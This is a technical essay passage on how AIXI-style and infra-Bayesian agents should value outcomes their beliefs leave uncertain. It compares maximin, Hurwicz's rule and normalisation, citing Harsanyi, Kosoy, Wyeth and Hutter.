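In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (2014, first printed in 1975) argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He is criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule to choose principles of justice. A similar objection applies to agents with incomplete hypotheses. Anyone might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, whatever they decide to do, but nobody chooses a plan by how well it works in that case.

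Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over its hypotheses, so it doesn't consider the worst case of everything it can imagine. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. In her view, such an agent assumes the worst only about things it cannot come to know.

Suppose an agent's prior gives a weight of 0.95 to a hypothesis under which action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 0.5. It gives the other 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything can happen, under which both actions are worth 0. The expected values are then 0.57 for A and 0.475 for B. The agent still chooses A, because a disaster that is equally bad whatever it does has no effect on its choice.

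A disaster that the agent can make less severe does affect the choice. Suppose there may be a hidden adversary that could turn the agent's unused energy against it. Burning the energy lowers the agent's value from 0.6 to 0.5 if there is no adversary, and raises its worst case from 0 to 0.5 if there is one. With a weight of 0.05 on the adversary, burning the energy is worth 0.5 and carrying on as normal is worth 0.57. The agent burns the energy only if the weight is above 1/6. If it merged the two hypotheses into a single credal set, it would always burn the energy.

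The agent can also learn how likely disasters are. Suppose a disaster is worth 0, and its chance per step is at most 10% under one hypothesis and at most one in a million under another. Each step without a disaster then shifts weight from the first hypothesis to the second.

If the disaster would kill the agent, this learning has the selection effect that Martin and colleagues found in AIXI, because the agent only sees histories in which it has survived. The reply also depends on the agent's prior, because the original objection remains if the prior includes no hypothesis that limits the chance of disaster, or gives such hypotheses too little weight. So an infra-Bayesian agent still needs probabilities for its hypotheses, even if it doesn't need them for the details each hypothesis leaves open.

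### Approximating a value from below

The argument from computability is that an agent should use the Choquet value because a program can approximate it from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this is possible under suitable conditions. It may not be possible if a designer gives stopped histories other utilities. The argument depends on the premise that an agent's values should be approximable from below if possible.

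An approximation of AIXI's belief has a larger gap than the belief itself, because at any stage of the computation some programs have not yet printed their next symbol but will do so later. If the agent treats the whole gap pessimistically, its estimate is a lower bound that further computation can raise but never lower. Such a bound is useful to an agent like AIXItl, which relies on estimates that are provably never too high.

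The worst-case value can be approximated from below, but that doesn't show that a policy is worth only its lower bound. A value of 0 for every policy would be even easier to compute, and nobody would recommend that. The worst case is also not the only choice with this property, because a designer can make stopping slightly worse than any continuation and still approximate the value from below.

If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a program can compute them to any precision, the best case can also be approximated, but from above. Applying the theorem to 1 minus the utility gives upper bounds that fall towards the highest expectation. In the earlier example, where the half-lost semimeasure generates a binary number, these bounds fall through 7/8, 13/16 and 25/32 towards 3/4, while the lower bounds on the lowest expectation rise towards 1/4. The agent can therefore approximate both ends of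 the range, and computability is a reason to prefer the lower end only if the agent needs estimates that are never too high.

Wyeth and Hutter write that treating semimeasures as imprecise beliefs does not in itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead.

### What an agent cannot steer

AIXI chooses actions by predicting their consequences. If it can't predict some part of the future, it can't select actions that make that part go well. Unless someone else is steering that part, the result will probably be about average, which is worse than a result AIXI has selected. So AIXI should value what it can't predict below what it can achieve elsewhere.

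The reasoning is plausible, but it supports a value near the average rather than the minimum. Someone who guesses on a quiz with 20 questions and five options each will get four right on average. A guesser has only about a 1.2% chance of getting every question wrong, and doing so reliably requires as much knowledge as getting them all right. If the score is the fraction of correct answers, guessing is worth 0.2, which corresponds to Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.8 on the worst case. Guessing coin flips would correspond to a weight of 0.5, so the argument doesn't support any one weight.

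Another version of the argument is based on entropy. Uncontrolled events tend to break down order, and most of what people value depends on order. But some orderly arrangements are worse than disorder. An abandoned minefield is more dangerous than bare ground, so random decay of the mines would make the field safer.

The argument does not cover other agents, whose plans can change the answer. An opponent with opposite interests may push the unpredictable part towards the minimum, while a helpful teacher may push it well above the average. Kosoy points out in the AXRP interview that zero-sum games therefore suit a maximin agent. For other non-cooperative games, she expected infra-Bayesian agents to learn to play only rationalizable strategies, which are roughly those that make sense against opponents who also reason well. The agents would then get at least the maximin payoff within this smaller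 set of strategies. She said she believed this could be proved, but did not present it as an existing theorem.

### Short programs with bad endings

Wyeth suggests that AIXI's mixture may already include some pessimism. Suppose a short program can print a history x. A slightly longer program can print x and then output the percepts that lead to the worst continuation. Because this program is also short, the universal mixture gives it a relatively high weight. An agent with this prior therefore expects the worst to some extent, even if it uses ordinary expected utility.

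Wyeth attaches two conditions to this argument. First, u_min, the lowest utility still possible after each history, must be computable, because otherwise a program can't find the worst continuation. Second, u_min must not depend on the agent's actions, because an environment supplies only the percepts and can't force the agent to take the actions that the worst continuation might require.

The same construction works for the best continuation if a program can compute the highest utility still possible after each history. Wyeth thinks this condition may be less natural, because u_min has a special role in the computability results. If a program can compute both limits, the mixture favours both extremes, and the agent behaves somewhat as if it used Hurwicz's rule.

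The balance between the extremes depends on the lengths of the programs. If the program with the best ending is three bits longer than the program with the worst, its weight is one eighth as large, and together they act like a Hurwicz weight of 8/9 on the worst case. If both have the same length, the weight is 1/2. For utilities that are sums of rewards, one program repeats the lowest reward and the other repeats the highest, so there is little reason to expect a large difference in length. The lengths also depend on the choice of universal computer.

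Both extremes may matter little after a long, regular history. Suppose the agent has seen n zeros. A program that prints exactly n zeros and then changes has to specify n, while a program that always prints 0 doesn't. For most numbers near one million, specifying n takes about 20 bits or more, so the program that changes has at most about a millionth of the other program's weight, up to a constant factor.

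A theorem about algorithms appears to support the pessimistic reading, but its argument doesn't carry over to utilities between 0 and 1. If an algorithm's inputs come from a universal distribution, its average running time equals its worst-case running time up to a constant factor, because a short program can find the slowest input of a given size. Running times are never negative, so one very slow input can dominate the average. With utilities between 0 and 1, a 1% probability of the worst continuation lowers the expected utility by at most 0.01, and a 1% probability of the best continuation can offset this.

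Even if the short programs favoured bad endings, that would be an argument for using the mixture's own probabilities. An agent that also assigned all the missing probability to the worst continuation would be more pessimistic than those probabilities imply.

### What each rule has to add

A belief with missing probability does not determine a value by itself, and none of these arguments changes that. Each rule needs a further premise, as shown by the choice between a sure 0.4 and a bet on the first symbol of the half-lost semimeasure.

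| Rule | Further premise | Value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The missing probability divides in the same proportions as the rest | 1/2 | Bet |
| Hurwicz | There is a justified weight α for the worst case | 3/4 − α/2 | Bet if α is below 0.7 |
| Maximin | The agent should maximise its guarantee, or the environment is hostile | 1/4 | Take 0.4 |

The premise behind normalisation is a claim about the world, so the agent can test it to some extent. If percepts keep arriving after some hypotheses have stopped predicting, the agent can compare those percepts with the normalised predictions. Lattimore and colleagues' theorem supports normalisation for computable patterns. The premise is least convincing where almost all the probability is missing, because the value is then based on very little evidence.

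Hurwicz's rule avoids this extreme but needs a weight on the worst case, which neither the belief nor the arguments above determine. As with the Choquet value, the agent's best plan stays best over time, because the agent can give each stopped history a fixed weighted average of its worst and best continuations and then maximise ordinary expected utility under P. But unlike that value, the Hurwicz value can't in general be approximated from below by a program, because the best continuation may get worse as the history grows. It also depends on both the lowest and the highest reward the designer lists, while maximin depends only on the lowest.

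Maximin needs no such number, but favourable experience can't refute its worst-case assumption, because a hostile environment might give good results to lure the agent. If the true environment is computable and never loses probability, the share missing from AIXI's predictions tends to zero for the actions it takes, so the three rules increasingly agree about those actions. They can still disagree about actions the agent has never tried. If maximin rejects an action because too much of its probability is missing, the agent may never collect the evidence that would reduce the missing share.
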